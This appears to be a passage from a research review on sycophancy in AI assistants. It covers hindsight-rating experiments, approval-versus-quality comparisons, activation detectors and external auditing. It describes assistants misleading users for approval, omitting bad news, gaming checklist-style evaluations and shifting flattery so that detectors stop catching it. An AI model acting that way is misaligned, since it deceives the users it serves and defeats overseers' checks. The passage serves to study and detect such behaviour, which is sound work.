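The researchers trained two shopping assistants from the same small Llama model. AI raters judged one on the conversation alone, and judged the other after also seeing a simulated outcome of the user's decision. Two hundred people then shopped for products with hidden features. Each person received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asked one of the assistants about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement.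 Afterward, all participants rated the service again, and buyers could return the item.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Users' immediate satisfaction ratings barely distinguished an assistant that misled them from one that served them well, but their later ratings showed the difference. A company could therefore track the gap between early and late ratings for each version of its assistant. If flattery became subtler, early ratings might hold steady while later ones fell.

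This works only when people find out what happened. Participants who bought nothing got no further information, so an assistant that talked them out of a good purchase would have gone undetected. The booking model that discouraged travel in the experiment by Williams and colleagues could go undetected for the same reason. The outcome of a café plan might not be known for a year, and a good location could make a bad forecast look right.

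Hindsight ratings are the only measure here that researchers have already used as a training target with good results for people. Simulation makes these ratings practical because nobody has to wait a year or lose money. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator doesn't reward the assistant for misleading users, because what the assistant tells them can't change the simulated outcome. But a simulator that predicted most cafés would be full would still reward optimistic advice. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture decisions whose effects unfold in several stages.

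### Comparing approval with quality

Independent judges can look for problems that users haven't discovered. For the café plan, users would rate each review, and accountants who hadn't seen the ratings would record whether it named the plan's main flaws. If approval rose from one version of the assistant to the next while the accountants' scores stayed level or fell, something else would have to explain the rise, such as flattery or a more pleasant style.

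The measure of quality has to suit the kind of sycophancy. Naveed and Fain's four versions scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test, although they differed greatly in accuracy under pressure. A company that compared approval with general knowledge scores would have missed this difference. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so they couldn't tell whether people would prefer a less accurate answer. A better test would have users and experts judge the same answers.

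Keough found that the correlation between an answer's sycophancy score and its untruthfulness score rose from 0.30 to 0.41 to 0.50 across the three Gemini generations. This could mean that pleasing the user reduced accuracy more in later models, but the same AI judge gave both scores.

Judges can share users' blind spots, particularly if they are AI models trained on similar ratings. Human judges also disagree with one another. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, two research assistants' scores for the same replies correlated at only 0.41, and experts disagree about whether some implicit behaviours are sycophantic. Concrete questions, such as whether the review mentions the forecast, leave less room for disagreement than a general score for flattery.

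Concrete questions are also easier to game. If developers rewarded assistants for naming a plan's main flaw, an assistant might list the forecast among minor risks on the last page. That would satisfy a checklist but leave the owner confident in the plan, much like token disagreement. Judges should also ask users what they now believe about the forecast.

### Looking inside the model

An omission is hard to detect in the text of an answer, but it may be easier to detect in the model's activations. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared three behaviours: sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim), genuine agreement (repeating a true one) and sycophantic praise (exaggerated compliments to the user). They used simple arithmetic and factual questions, and kept only those the model answered correctly when the user expressed no view.

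The direction for each behaviour was the average difference in activations, the same method Yang and colleagues used for sycophancy as a whole. Directions were compared by cosine similarity, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In the early layers, agreement with true claims and agreement with false ones had a similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.07, so the activations distinguished true claims from false ones even when the model repeated both in its answers. Praise had little in common with either kind of agreement in any layer.

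Vennemeyer and colleagues then added each direction to the activations to see what it changed. In the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers. The larger of its effects on the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point. The effects overlapped more in a Llama model, where the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9. In longer conversations, changing agreement this way did not change praise.

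Training could therefore reduce praise without affecting agreement, which is one of the conditions for flattery to change form. The experiments don't show that agreement replaces praise when praise lowers ratings. They also leave out framing, omission and emotional comfort, which matter most for subtler approval-seeking, and they treat deserved and undeserved strong praise alike.

A single sycophancy detector could easily miss this shift. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) arranges answers on a seven-level scale from least to most sycophantic. An AI judge scored 175 of these answers from 0 to 4 on several traits, including the two below.

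| Level of sycophancy | Overt flattery | Conforming to the user's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| −2 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| −1 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.56 |
| +1 | 4.00 | 1.68 |
| +2 | 4.00 | 0.96 |
| +3 | 4.00 | 0.96 |

Overt flattery quickly rises to its maximum, while conformity rises only slightly and then falls. A detector built from such examples would probably respond mostly to compliments, so its readings could drop as an assistant switched to quiet agreement. Researchers would need a separate detector for each behaviour. To detect omissions, they could look for signs of the forecast problem in the model's activations and compare these with what it tells the owner. A simpler check, which needs no access to activations, is to present the same plan as a stranger's in a new chat and ask for its biggest flaw. If the assistant names the forecast there but not to the owner,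 ignorance doesn't explain the omission.

Developers could also train against these directions. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which such penalties reduced sycophantic answers. But training might instead change how the model represents the behaviour, so that the behaviour continues but the detector no longer picks it up. Developers should keep at least one detector out of training and check it against the model's answers.

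### What outsiders can check

Outside researchers can already do much of this work. They can send fixed prompts to public apps, create paired accounts, recruit people to rate saved answers, and contact them again after an outcome. Testing apps is laborious because companies try to block automated visitors and often change their pages. With open models, outsiders can also examine activations and keep old versions running indefinitely. Yang and colleagues could trace sycophancy through training only because the developers had published intermediate checkpoints and most of the training data.

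For closed assistants, only the developer can link a thumbs-up to the rated answer, the user's history and the next training run. The developer also holds its A/B test results, the system prompts for each version, and the models it has withdrawn from the public. Outsiders could show that an assistant now gives fewer compliments and leaves out more bad news, but without this evidence they couldn't show that users' ratings were the cause.

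Developers could release much of the missing evidence without publishing anyone's conversations. After each update, they could report how much extra approval users gave to overt and implicit flattery, with separate figures for new and long-standing users. They could also report how often the model produced each kind of flattery on a fixed set of prompts, when they changed the model or its instructions, and whether they used ratings from live users. Outside evaluators could check the prompt results by repeating the tests, but they would need access to the company's records to check the approval figures.
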